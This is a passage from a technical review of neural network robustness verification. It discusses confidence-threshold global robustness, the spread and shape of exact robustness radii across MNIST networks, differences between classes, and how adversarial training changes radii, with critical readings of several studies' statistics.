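These thresholds are probably too pessimistic about real images, because the verifier covers every possible arrangement of pixels, and almost all of those are meaningless noise. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen searched 70,000 dataset images instead, the highest margin at which brightening by up to 0.25 changed the classification was 8% of the maximum, compared with 28% over all inputs. The fragile inputs that this network classifies most confidently therefore don't seem to be digits.

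Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, expressed the confidence threshold as a softmax probability. They tested four networks with up to 50 units that classify people, such as loan applicants, from tabular data. For the network trained on German credit records, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 70% and proved robustness above 75%, even for large distances. The other three networks were robust above 50%.

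This result is less impressive than it sounds. A two-class network is always at least 50% confident, so a 50% threshold excludes almost nothing. A network that passes at this threshold over long distances must either give nearly the same answer whatever the numerical inputs are, or have low confidence over wide regions. Athavale and colleagues note that without a threshold, only a network that gives every input the same label could pass.

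The scaling argument also applies to the thresholds. Halving all the credit network's scores would lower its threshold from 75% to 63% without changing any label or radius, so a lower threshold does not indicate a more robust network. The important quantity is how many real inputs lie above the threshold.

One of the networks that passed at 50% predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. High confidence protected its predictions against small numerical changes, but not against switching one category. When Athavale and colleagues let a person's recorded ethnicity change and kept the other features nearly fixed, they found cases in which the prediction changed despite a confidence above 99%. They could rule out such changes only above 99.9% confidence, and the proof took almost three hours.

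Their method approximates softmax with an error that grows with the number of classes. By their formula, the error is close to zero for two classes but can reach about 0.5 for ten, which would make most confidence thresholds meaningless for a digit classifier. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, confirmed the problem on a five-class network, where the earlier tool reported false counterexamples. Their new tool uses the simpler fact that confidence above 90%, for example, implies a lead of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, over every other class. It also tracks the difference between the two copies of the network directly, which gives tighter bounds.

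With these changes, the tool handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 in the earlier evaluation. At distance 0.001, it proved that three networks were robust wherever their confidence exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 90% for a network that classifies particles at CERN, 70% for an ACAS Xu network (within a restricted range of inputs), and 60% for a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. At distance 0.01, the activity network needed a threshold of 99%. Training had kept many of that network's weights small, which makes verification easier, so other networks of its size may be harder to verify.

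The 2026 study also introduced a weaker property, which allows a confident answer to change as long as the new answer isn't also confident. This suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. For the activity network at distance 0.01, the tool proved the weaker property above 90% confidence and found a counterexample at 60%. It could neither prove nor refute the original property at either threshold.

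A proof of either kind is of little use if no input reaches the confidence threshold. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) checks for this, using networks built from logic gates instead of weighted sums. A binary search finds the lowest threshold at which a network is robust to a given number of flipped bits in each numerical feature, and a solver then looks for a valid input that reaches it. For four or five flips on census data with two income classes, no valid input reached the threshold in any of the five trained networks.

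## How radii are spread across images and networks, 2023 to 2025

On a single network, two handwritten digits can have radii that differ by a factor of more than ten. Neither an average nor robust accuracy at one distance shows this spread. Bosman and colleagues studied it in a 2023 workshop paper and a much longer 2025 journal article.

Bosman and colleagues measured twelve fully connected MNIST networks that verification researchers often use as test cases. All twelve had ordinary training, with training accuracies from 74.5% to 99.7%. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any it misclassified. They tested distances from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, so the true radius is usually up to 0.002 larger than the recorded one.

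To save time, the researchers ran two queries at once for each image, because the answer to one can make the other unnecessary. On the training images, this cut the average wait from 2.7 hours per image to 1.9, but used a quarter more processor time. The whole measurement took 8,132 processor hours, which is why the samples are small.

| Network | Layers of weights | Weights | Mean radius, training | Mean radius, test | Lowest, training | Lowest, test |
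| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| relu_4_1024 | 4 | 2,913,000 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| net_256x4 | 5 | 400,000 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| relu_9_200 | 9 | 440,000 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| net_256x6 | 7 | 532,000 | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| relu_6_200 | 6 | 319,000 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| relu_6_100 | 6 | 119,000 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
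| relu_9_100 | 9 | 150,000 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| relu_3_50 | 3 | 42,000 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| relu_3_100 | 3 | 89,000 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| net | 3 | 669,000 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| net_256x2 | 3 | 269,000 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| nn | 3 | 269,000 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The mean radius on training images ranges from about 8 to 19 grey levels. Carlini and colleagues found a mean radius of at most 0.061, or about 16 grey levels, for ten images of digits on a smaller network, so their early result was fairly typical.

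Every network also has at least one image with a recorded radius of 0.007 or less (about two grey levels). The minimum radius depends on a single image, so it can change sharply from one sample to the next. On net_256x4, it is 0.001 for the training images and 0.011 for the test images. It also predicts the other radii poorly. The network relu_4_1024 has a low minimum but the highest median of the twelve. The network called net has the highest minimum on training images but one of the lowest means.

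Depth seems to matter more than size. The five networks with three layers of weights have the five lowest means on training images. With hidden layers of 100 units, the mean is 0.057 for three layers of weights, 0.065 for six and 0.064 for nine. With 256 units, it is 0.037 for three, 0.072 for five and 0.071 for seven. Bosman and colleagues didn't try to isolate depth, and the networks' training may also differ, so this pattern still needs to be tested.

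Fast certificates could have suggested the opposite, that radii shrink as networks get deeper. On Liu and colleagues' networks with 100 ReLUs per hidden layer, the average certified radius fell from 0.0162 with three hidden layers to 0.0127 with five. A certificate's errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer, so its bounds can fall even if the true radii don't.

Bosman and colleagues also measured some ordinarily trained networks of other kinds, but many more of these searches did not finish. The mean radius on test images was between 0.138 and 0.150 for one convolutional MNIST network and between 0.127 and 0.143 for another, about twice that of the best fully connected network. Two fully connected networks for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, had mean radii of only about two to four grey levels.

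### Curves that cross

A robustness distribution is easiest to read as a cumulative curve. The horizontal axis is distance, and the height of the curve, F(ε), is the share of images with a radius of at most ε. If misclassified images are left out, robust accuracy at ε is 1 − F(ε). The steeper the curve, the closer together the radii are.

If one network's curve is below another's everywhere, the first is more robust at every distance, as with relu_4_1024 and nn on the training images. If the curves cross, which network is more robust depends on the distance, as with relu_4_1024 and net. The 2025 article compared these two at 0.012, a common choice in verification research, and at 0.04. Bosman, Münz and colleagues made the same comparison with about ten times as many images in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (2024).

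| Sample | Distance | Robust accuracy, net | Robust accuracy, relu_4_1024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 100 training images | 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| About 100 training images | 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| About 1,000 images | 0.012 | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| About 1,000 images | 0.04 | 40.4% | 71.9% |

At a distance of 0.012, net is robust on more images than relu_4_1024, but at 0.04 the order reverses, so a test at only one of these distances would not show which network is more robust at the other. The radii on net are bunched together, with few very small and few large. Those on relu_4_1024 are more spread out, so it is robust on slightly fewer images at short distances and many more at longer ones.

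The larger sample confirms that net is much worse at 0.04, but its lead at 0.012 nearly disappears. These figures exclude misclassified images, and relu_4_1024 misclassifies more images than net does. Counting those images as failures would give net a lead of about 5 to 7 percentage points at 0.012 in the larger sample.

Even similar averages can conceal a crossing. The mean radius is the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line:

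mean radius = ∫ (1 − F(ε)) dε

Two networks can have nearly the same mean radius but differ in which is more robust at a given distance. On training images, relu_4_1024 and net_256x6 have mean radii of 0.073 and 0.071, but relu_4_1024 is more robust at distances below 0.06 and net_256x6 is more robust at 0.08 and above.

### The shape of the distribution

If the radii of every network followed the same type of curve, a few images would be enough to estimate the whole distribution. Liu and colleagues had proposed the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Bosman and colleagues proposed the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius is normally distributed. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of large values, so its mean is higher than its median. For example, the radii of training images on relu_9_200 have a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038.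 If they are log-normal, their median is about 0.064.

Bosman and colleagues tested the proposal with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. One curve comes from the measured radii, and the other is either a theoretical curve or a second set of measurements. The test rejects the hypothesis that the two match if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For n images and a theoretical curve, the gap must exceed about 1.36/√n, or about 14 percentage points for 100 images.

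The test rejected the log-normal shape for only one of the twelve networks, net_256x4. If all twelve distributions were log-normal and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one rejection.

But with about 100 images, the test can barely distinguish a normal distribution from a log-normal one. Normal and log-normal curves with the mean and standard deviation of relu_9_200 differ by at most about 10 points, and a rejection requires 14. Normally distributed radii could therefore easily have passed as log-normal. The 14-point threshold also assumes that the theoretical curve was fixed in advance. Bosman and colleagues plotted log-normal curves fitted to the measured radii, and if they tested against those curves, the appropriate threshold would be only about 9 points.

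They also measured 400 further training images on five of the networks, and this time the test rejected the log-normal shape. They attributed the rejections to the test, calling it overly conservative for large samples, especially with values on a grid. Sample size alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result, because the threshold falls to about 7 points with 400 images, so the test can detect departures that it would miss with 100.

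Rounding to the grid is a better explanation, and may account for some of the rejections. On the networks with the smallest radii, a single step of 0.002 can contain about 6% of the images, so the measured curve jumps by that much. Still, the log-normal curve is at best a good approximation, and it may not extend to other kinds of network. The test rejected it for the two ordinarily trained convolutional MNIST networks and the two fully connected traffic-sign networks, although unfinished searches may have distorted those distributions.

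The evidence for a normal shape is weaker still. Liu and colleagues tested the first 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 networks with D'Agostino and Pearson's test, which checks a distribution for lopsidedness and for unusually heavy or light tails. They reported that 25 networks passed at the 5% level. But their table lists 12 networks with p-values below 0.05, so only 22 passed. The count of 25 matches a threshold of 1%.

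More importantly, those radii came from a fast certificate. Liu and colleagues also computed exact radii for only one network, and these failed the test even though their histogram looked roughly normal. A certificate that is looser for some images than for others can change the shape of the distribution. For example, if it underestimates large radii the most, it shortens the long tail and makes a lopsided distribution look more symmetrical.

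A normal distribution also can't be exactly right, because it allows negative radii. With the mean of 0.030 and standard deviation of 0.022 measured on nn, it would give about 9% of images a negative radius. A log-normal distribution allows only positive radii, so it is the more plausible approximation for networks whose radii are small and vary widely.

Bosman and colleagues suggest that a log-normal shape might come from the gradients of ordinarily trained networks, which earlier research had found to be nearly log-normal. Gradients could have this effect because the radius is the lead divided by its average rate of fall, so the logarithm of the radius is the logarithm of the lead minus the logarithm of that rate. If these two logarithms are jointly normal across images, the radius is log-normal. Nobody has shown that this happens in these networks, and Bosman and colleagues leave the cause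 open.

### Training images and test images

Using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training images and new images on any of the twelve networks. Training images might have had larger radii because training uses them to adjust the decision boundary. The researchers concluded that measuring training images is enough to judge a network's overall robustness.

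This conclusion needs the same caution as the log-normal finding. With 100 images in each set, the largest gap between the curves must be at least about 19 percentage points to be significant. If the test images' radii were all 7% smaller, the largest gap on a typical network in this group would be only about 5 points, and the significance test would nearly always miss it.

The averages suggest a difference of about that size. In the table above, the mean radius is lower on test images for ten of the twelve networks and equal for the other two. The average drop is 0.004 (one grey level), about 7% of the mean. Another table in the article gives higher test means for nn and relu_4_1024, which would reduce the ten to eight. The twelve results are not independent, because every network was measured on nearly the same 200 images. The first 100 test digits may be slightly harder than the first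 100 training digits.

The 2024 study by Bosman and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, with 100 of each digit in each group, on three of the networks. At that size, a gap of about 6 points is significant. The radii of training and test images differed significantly on net, but not on relu_4_1024 or net_256x4. So the two groups do not always have the same distribution, and the earlier sample was probably too small to show the difference on net.

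For a rough picture of a network, though, 100 images do fairly well. Bosman and colleagues compared their original training images with the 400 further ones on the same five networks:

| Network | Mean radius, 100 images | Mean radius, 400 images | p-value for a difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| relu_9_200 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.72 |
| net_256x4 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.64 |
| net_256x6 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 1.00 |
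| nn | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.81 |
| net_256x2 | 0.037 | 0.039 | 0.30 |

No mean changed by more than 0.005, so the means are accurate enough to distinguish net_256x2 from net_256x4, but not to rank the four networks with means between 0.071 and 0.073.

Both comparisons leave out misclassified images, so they don't cover the most basic difference between training and test images, which is the error rate. In the 2024 sample, net misclassified 4 of the 1,000 training images and 25 of the 1,000 test images. If those images counted as having a radius of zero, the test distribution would look slightly worse.

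### Fragile images or fragile networks

Two networks can have identical robustness distributions even if entirely different images are fragile in each. To measure how closely the networks' rankings of images by robustness matched, Bosman and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for all 66 pairs of the twelve networks, using only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly.

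| Images | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.55 | 0.18 (net and relu_4_1024) | 0.82 (relu_6_100 and relu_6_200) |
| Test | 0.39 | 0.13 (net and relu_4_1024) | 0.72 (net_256x4 and net_256x6) |

If an image's rank on a network is the sum of a part that comes from the image alone and a part specific to that image on that network, then the average correlation between networks is the share of the variation in rank that comes from the image alone. Under this model, that share is about 55% for training images and about 39% for test images. The early assumption that some images are fragile for any network is therefore partly right, but on new images most of the variation depends on the network.

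The correlation also varies widely between pairs of networks. If the radii are roughly log-normal, a correlation of 0.82 means that two networks put about 81% of image pairs in the same order, and a correlation of 0.13 means about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With fewer than 100 images, a correlation of 0.13 can't be distinguished from zero.

The pair with the lowest correlation, net and relu_4_1024, is also the pair whose curves cross at short distances. The two networks differ in how their radii are spread and in which images have small radii. Anyone who needs a system to be reliable on particular images would therefore have to measure those images on the network the system uses.

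Bosman and colleagues noticed that radii tend to correlate more strongly between networks with similar architectures. Their examples were relu_6_100, relu_6_200 and relu_9_100, whose correlations on training images are between 0.67 and 0.82. They contrasted these with nn, which correlates less with the other networks and which they described as very different in architecture. But in their list of networks, nn and net_256x2 have the same number of layers, units and weights, and the correlation between these two is only 0.41 on training images and 0.34 on test images.

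Training may better explain why nn agrees so little with the other networks. It classifies only 74.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 99.5% for net_256x2. The two networks that agree least with the rest, relu_4_1024 and nn, also have the lowest training accuracy. Without them, the mean correlation on test images rises from 0.39 to about 0.46. Bosman and colleagues acknowledged that similar architectures might agree less if their training differed.

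Agreement was lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs. The correlation between relu_9_200 and relu_3_50 fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Bosman and colleagues suggested that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they all trained on, but less so on new ones. This is plausible because all the networks fit the same labels at the same points. Chance could also account for part of the drop, because all 66 correlations come from the same small set of images, and an unusual sample would affect most of them at once.

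Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but this does not imply such a correlation. If an adversarial example for network A at distance 0.08 also fools network B, this proves only that B's radius for that image is at most 0.08.

Transfer can therefore be perfect while the ranks are reversed. If one image has a radius of 0.02 on A and 0.06 on B, and another has 0.06 on A and 0.02 on B, changes of 0.08 could fool both networks on both images. Two networks could also have the same radius for every image but have their nearest adversarial examples in different directions, so that none of them transfers. Bosman and colleagues found that the adversarial examples for the same image differed between networks, and that the networks often assigned them to different wrong classes.

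### Summarising a distribution in one number

A whole curve is awkward to use when choosing between many networks, but the usual summaries also have drawbacks. Robust accuracy depends on a distance chosen in advance, and the mean radius can be high even if many images have tiny radii. Bastani and colleagues' adversarial severity averages only the small radii, but it also needs a chosen distance.

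In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed fixing the share of failures instead of the distance. Their robustness margin is the distance ε at which a share σ of correctly classified images have a radius below ε. With σ = 5%, it is the distance that 95% of those images withstand. To find it on the cumulative curve, one starts at 5% on the vertical axis and reads off the distance, whereas finding robust accuracy starts from a chosen distance. They argue that practitioners usually know what error rate they can accept, but not what distance to test.

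They gave two ways to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the margin. The first sorts the measured radii and makes no assumption about their distribution. With 100 images and σ = 5%, the interval runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. The second assumes that the radii are log-normal and uses the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms, so every image contributes to the estimate.

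Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the methods by drawing repeated samples of 10 to 850 radii from those already measured on net, relu_4_1024 and net_256x4. When one network had a larger margin, the log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify it reliably, and the sorting method needed at least 200. With too few images, both methods usually gave overlapping intervals and so ranked neither network above the other. However, with fewer than 20 images, the sorting method often ranked one network above another when their margins were equal.

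This failure occurs because sorting the measured radii can't produce an estimate below the smallest one. With 20 images, the true 5% point is below the smallest measured radius 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At least 72 images are needed for the smallest radius to serve as the lower end of a 95% interval with equal error on each side.

The log-normal method relies on the radii following a log-normal distribution in the lower tail, where the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is least sensitive. Kielhöfer and colleagues therefore checked its intervals against the sorting method's result with 850 radii. The two were consistent on all three networks, including net_256x4, for which the earlier test had rejected a log-normal shape. This is encouraging for practical use, but three small MNIST networks are too few to show that the method works in general.

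The networks also rank differently by margin than by mean radius. At σ = 5%, net and relu_4_1024 have the same margin, and both beat net_256x4. By mean radius on the first 100 training images, relu_4_1024 and net_256x4 are practically equal and net is far behind. The tie in margin is consistent with the two networks' robust accuracies of 94.8% and 93.9% at 0.012, which put both margins at or just below that distance. It does not reflect the difference at 0.04, where relu_4_1024 has a robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points higher than net's.

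The tie also depends on leaving out misclassified images. In the 2024 sample of 1,000 test images, relu_4_1024 misclassified 6.5% and net misclassified 2.5%. If misclassified images counted as having a radius of zero, the margin at σ = 5% would be zero for relu_4_1024 but still positive for net.

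## Differences between classes, 2019 to 2026

A robustness distribution pools the images of all classes, so it can hide a class that is much more fragile than the rest. Such a class can exist even when accuracy is equal across classes. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives a toy example in which a classifier is about equally accurate on three classes, but one lies much closer to a decision boundary.

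A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that images of class A have values up to 0.2 and images of class B have values from 0.8 upwards. Any boundary between 0.2 and 0.8 classifies every image correctly. With the boundary at 0.3, the smallest radius is 0.1 for class A and 0.5 for class B. With the boundary at 0.5, both radii are 0.3. The two radii always add up to 0.6 because of the gap in the data, but their individual sizes depend on where the network places the boundary.

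A class can be fragile because its images lie close to those of other classes or because the network's decision boundary is too close to them. Measuring the robustness of the same images on several networks helps distinguish the two causes.

### Early evidence from attacks and certificates

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported large differences between classes, even in datasets with the same number of images in each class. On CIFAR-10, cats were the most vulnerable class. An adversarially trained residual network had an average accuracy of 48.8% under attack, but its accuracy on the weakest class was more than 30 percentage points lower. Differences between classes were usually larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

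Benz and colleagues attributed the differences mainly to similarity between classes. Cats and dogs share many features, and networks mistake each for the other about equally often.

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, used certified training at distance 0.2 on a small convolutional MNIST network. For each pair of digits, they then counted the test images of the first digit for which a fast certificate couldn't rule out misclassification as the second.

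| Original digit | Wrong digit | Images without a guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0.26% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.92% |
| 6 | 5 | 3.55% |
| 9 | 4 | about 10% |
| 4 | 9 | 10.08% |

Across all wrong digits, the share was 3.67% for images of 0 and 22.28% for images of 8. Zhang and Evans noted that the digits in vulnerable pairs tend to look alike. Their figures are upper bounds, so some of the differences may arise because the certificate is looser for some digits than for others. On a network without robust training, the certificate failed for every image and every pair, so comparing digits on such networks requires a complete verifier.

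### Exact radii for each digit

Bosman and colleagues made this comparison in their 2024 study of the ordinarily trained networks net, relu_4_1024 and net_256x4, again leaving out misclassified images. They had 100 training and 100 test images of each digit and allowed an hour per query, but about 2% of cases exceeded the time or memory limits.

The study compared the radii of every pair of digits with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The appendix labels the results as test statistics, but they are evidently p-values. For example, the entry comparing training and test images of 8 on relu_4_1024 is 1.000. A test statistic of 1.000 would mean that the two sets of radii don't overlap at all, but the study counts them as not significantly different.

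The table below gives the number of significant differences on test images. A p-value printed as 0.000 is below 0.0005, which is low enough to be significant even after allowing for the 45 comparisons on each network.

| Network | Accuracy per digit | Digit pairs with p below 0.05 (of 45) | Digit pairs with p below 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| net | 96.8–99.0% | 33 | 25 |
| relu_4_1024 | 82.9–99.7% | 36 | 26 |
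| net_256x4 | 95.9–99.1% | 38 | 31 |

If all digits were equally robust, about two pairs per network would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The detected differences are also fairly large, since samples of this size reveal only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. The remaining pairs may still differ by smaller amounts.

The result for `net` is the most informative because that network is almost equally accurate on every digit. Its radii for images of 1 still differ significantly from those for every other digit. However, `relu_4_1024` misclassifies 17% of all test images of 8, and leaving these out probably makes 8 look more robust than it is.

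Which pairs of digits differ in radius also depends on the network. Images of 2 and 3 have similar radii on net (p = 0.56) and net_256x4 (p = 0.52), but clearly different ones on relu_4_1024 (p below 0.0005). The radii for 0 and 8 are hard to tell apart on net but clearly different on the other two networks. Of the 45 pairs of digits, 26 differ significantly on all three networks, 17 on one or two, and 2 on none.

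The networks must differ in how robust they make the digits relative to one another, not just in overall robustness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends only on the order of the radii, so if every radius on relu_4_1024 were twice the radius on net, each pair of digits would have the same p-value on both networks, apart from the effect of misclassified images.

Bosman and colleagues report that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit.

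However, the variation in these three networks is probably larger than usual. Bosman and colleagues chose them for having the highest median or the highest minimum radius in their earlier sample, and the radii of net and relu_4_1024 were the least correlated of any pair among all twelve networks.

### Which wrong digit is nearest

Which wrong class a network predicts can matter as much as the size of the change that causes the error. Bosman and colleagues note, for example, that mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit sign for a stop sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. They therefore also measured targeted radii for images of the digit 9, with each of the other nine digits as the target.

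Robustness towards a chosen class is an older idea. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) credits it to Gopinath and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues had already computed targeted radii in 2017. The 2024 study added a comparison of whole distributions, one for each target digit.

The search covered distances up to 0.8. Robust radii are mostly limited to 0.5, but a targeted radius can be larger because the network may assign a uniform grey rectangle to a class other than the target.

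The nine target digits form 36 pairs. On test images, the radii differed significantly for 29 of these pairs on net, 33 on relu_4_1024 and 30 on net_256x4. The significance test treats the two sets of radii in each comparison as independent, although they come from the same images. If images far from one target also tend to be far from the others, assuming independence makes differences harder to detect, so the counts are probably conservative.

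Under the similarity explanation, 4 should be an especially close target for images of 9. But on each network, the radii towards 4 were statistically indistinguishable from those towards at least one digit that looks much less like a 9: 0, 3 and 7 on net, 8 on relu_4_1024, and 2 on net_256x4. The p-values don't show whether these radii are large or small, so 4 could still be among the nearest targets.

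Bosman and colleagues chose the digit 9 because Zhang and Evans's error rates for it varied most between targets, so the target may matter less for other digits. Bosman and colleagues also found three unexplained clusters in the radii towards 6 on net.

### The data or the network

Raw pixel distance can hardly explain why some digits are more fragile than others on ordinarily trained networks. The gaps Yang and colleagues measured between MNIST classes allow radii about five times the highest mean radius among the twelve networks in the previous section. Similarity between digits could still matter indirectly, because a 4 and a 9 share most of their strokes and a network therefore has fewer features to tell them apart.

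The evidence that class differences come from the data is stronger for photographs. In *GF-Score* (2026), Shah, Visavadiya and Padala scored each class on 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. Cats had the lowest score on 13 networks and dogs on the other 4, while cars had the highest on 10. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found a similar order with randomized smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Error rates were high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships.

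Shah and colleagues calculate their score from the network's confidence, though they describe it as a certified lower bound on the radius. Rescaling the logits can raise confidence without changing any radius, so the score can't be a valid lower bound for every network and is better read as a measure of confidence. Its ranking of classes within one network is still useful evidence if confidence tracks the radius similarly across classes.

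I'm more sceptical of their finding that more robust networks treat classes less equally. They measured inequality mainly as the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, which tends to grow when all the scores grow. In their results, inequality relative to the average score mostly falls as robustness increases. The strongest class scores about twice as high as the weakest on the network with the highest average score (0.654 compared with 0.335), but almost eleven times as high on one with a low average (0.258 compared with 0.024).

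Benz and colleagues' results suggest why digits and photographs might differ. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape, to compare how accuracy varied between classes on different architectures. The similarity was above 0.93 for all pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 but only 0.64 for two networks on MNIST. These figures measure accuracy on unchanged images, and MNIST networks make so few errors that chance may account for much of the disagreement. But if radii behave similarly, class differences depend more on the network for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

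Training may matter too. On ImageNet, the similarity was above 0.92 between adversarially trained networks and above 0.88 between ordinarily trained ones. The exact radii come from ordinarily trained digit classifiers, while much of the evidence that the data matters comes from robustly trained photograph classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the contrast is due to the dataset and how much to the training.

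Even the random seed can change a network's robustness considerably. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their accuracies was only 0.057 percentage points. At distance 0.007, a complete verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks.

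The choice of images doesn't explain the variation between networks, because networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half (a correlation of 0.986). Some of the variation may come from the verifier, since Le and Cao counted only successful proofs and allowed five minutes for each. Their result shows that boundaries can move a lot without any change in the data, but they didn't separate the digits, so it doesn't show whether the movement differs between classes.

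At least for ordinarily trained digit classifiers, a class's robustness on one network is a poor guide to its robustness on another, just as poor as for single images. This variation between networks gives some reason to hope that training can make fragile classes more robust.

### Training to protect weak classes

Zhang and Evans improved the guarantees for chosen classes by changing certified training to penalise only selected mistakes. When training penalised classifying 4s as 9s, the share of 4s without a guarantee at distance 0.2 fell from 10.08% to 1.02%. When it penalised every misclassification of 8s, the share of 8s without a guarantee fell from 22.28% to 5.75%. Clean error did not rise in either case.

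Part of each reduction may come from a tighter certificate, but the new figures are guaranteed upper bounds. At most 1.02% of the test images of 4 can be altered within that distance so that the network classifies them as 9s, so the resemblance between the two digits doesn't make a high error rate unavoidable. Protecting many classes at once was harder. For all odd digits together, the share of images without a guarantee fell only from 14.45% to 9.97%.

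Benz and colleagues tried to balance accuracy across classes by reweighting them after each pass through the training data, giving more weight to classes with below-average accuracy and less to the others. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this cut the gap under attack between average accuracy and accuracy on cats, the weakest class, from more than 30 percentage points to about 15. Accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, while the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so about half of the narrowing came from the lower average.

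A later method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) seems to sacrifice less accuracy on the stronger classes. Compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it substantially improved accuracy under attack for cats and deer and slightly reduced it for some stronger classes. It also had the lowest variance between classes of all the methods compared, under each of three attacks.

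These balancing results rely on attacks, so they don't establish that the radii became more equal. An attack may miss more adversarial examples in some classes than in others, and balanced training could change which classes those are. In 2024, Bosman and colleagues were running experiments on networks retrained for fairness and on German traffic signs, where how serious a mistake is depends on which sign the network confuses with which. Their 2025 article includes traffic-sign networks, but its robustness distributions describe whole networks rather than individual classes.

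Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier offers another way to compare classes, because it computes a separate confidence threshold for each pair of original and target class. They ran it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of clothing. Their main tables average over the pairs, which hides differences between classes. Running the verifier before and after balanced training could show whether the weakest pairs improve, though only on small networks.

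## How robust training changes the spread of radii, 2024 to 2026

On Carlini and colleagues' small network, adversarial training moved adversarial examples about four times further away. That figure is an average over a few images, so it doesn't show whether all images gained or mainly the fragile ones did. Bosman and colleagues therefore measured whole distributions of radii before and after robust training in the second half of their 2025 article.

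Adversarial training took two forms. Single-step training generated its examples with the fast gradient sign method, and PGD training used projected gradient descent. The training distance for the fully connected MNIST networks was 0.2 with single-step training and 0.3 with PGD, and for CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs it was eight grey levels with both.

### Fully connected MNIST networks

Bosman and colleagues retrained nn and relu_4_1024, which had the lowest and highest median radius of their twelve ordinarily trained networks. The table gives results for the first 100 test images, excluding misclassified ones. The last column gives the share of radii known only to within a wider interval because of time-outs or memory errors.

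| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Lowest radius | Mean radius | Wider intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nn | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.031 | 5% |
| nn | Single-step | 91.0% | 0.007 | 0.174 | 31% |
| nn | PGD | 80.2% | 0.007 | 0.268 | 35% |
| relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.005 | 0.073 | 19% |
| relu_4_1024 | Single-step | 97.8% | 0.017 | 0.223 | 36% |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 78.2% | 0.007 | 0.290 | 31% |

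With robust training, the mean radius rose by a factor of three to nine. The unfinished searches barely affect this result, because the gap between the largest proven distance and the smallest adversarial one averaged at most 0.003, less than one grey level. Bosman and colleagues stress that radii increased across the whole distribution, not only for the least robust images.

However, the most fragile images gained little in absolute terms. On relu_4_1024 with PGD training, the mean radius is 74 grey levels, but at least one test image has an adversarial example within about two. Some images' radii can also shrink even when the overall curve is higher. Carlini and colleagues found that 7 of 35 targeted radii shrank.

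Single-step training raised accuracy on both networks despite the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, probably because the original networks were poorly trained. Bosman and colleagues took them from earlier research, but tuned the learning rate and other settings when they retrained them. The ordinarily trained net_256x2 has as many layers and weights as nn and is 99.5% accurate, so a network of that size can be far more accurate than the original nn was. Poor training doesn't explain the original nn's small radii, though, because net_256x2 also has small radii. Their mean is 0.034, about a fifth of the mean on nn after single-step training.

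PGD training gave the largest radii, but the table overstates its advantage by leaving out misclassified images. On relu_4_1024, the PGD-trained version classified 77 of the 100 test images correctly, and the single-step version classified all 100. If misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, both versions have a mean radius of 0.223. On nn, the PGD-trained version still has the larger mean, 0.206 compared with 0.155, but this difference may come from the larger training distance rather than the better attack.

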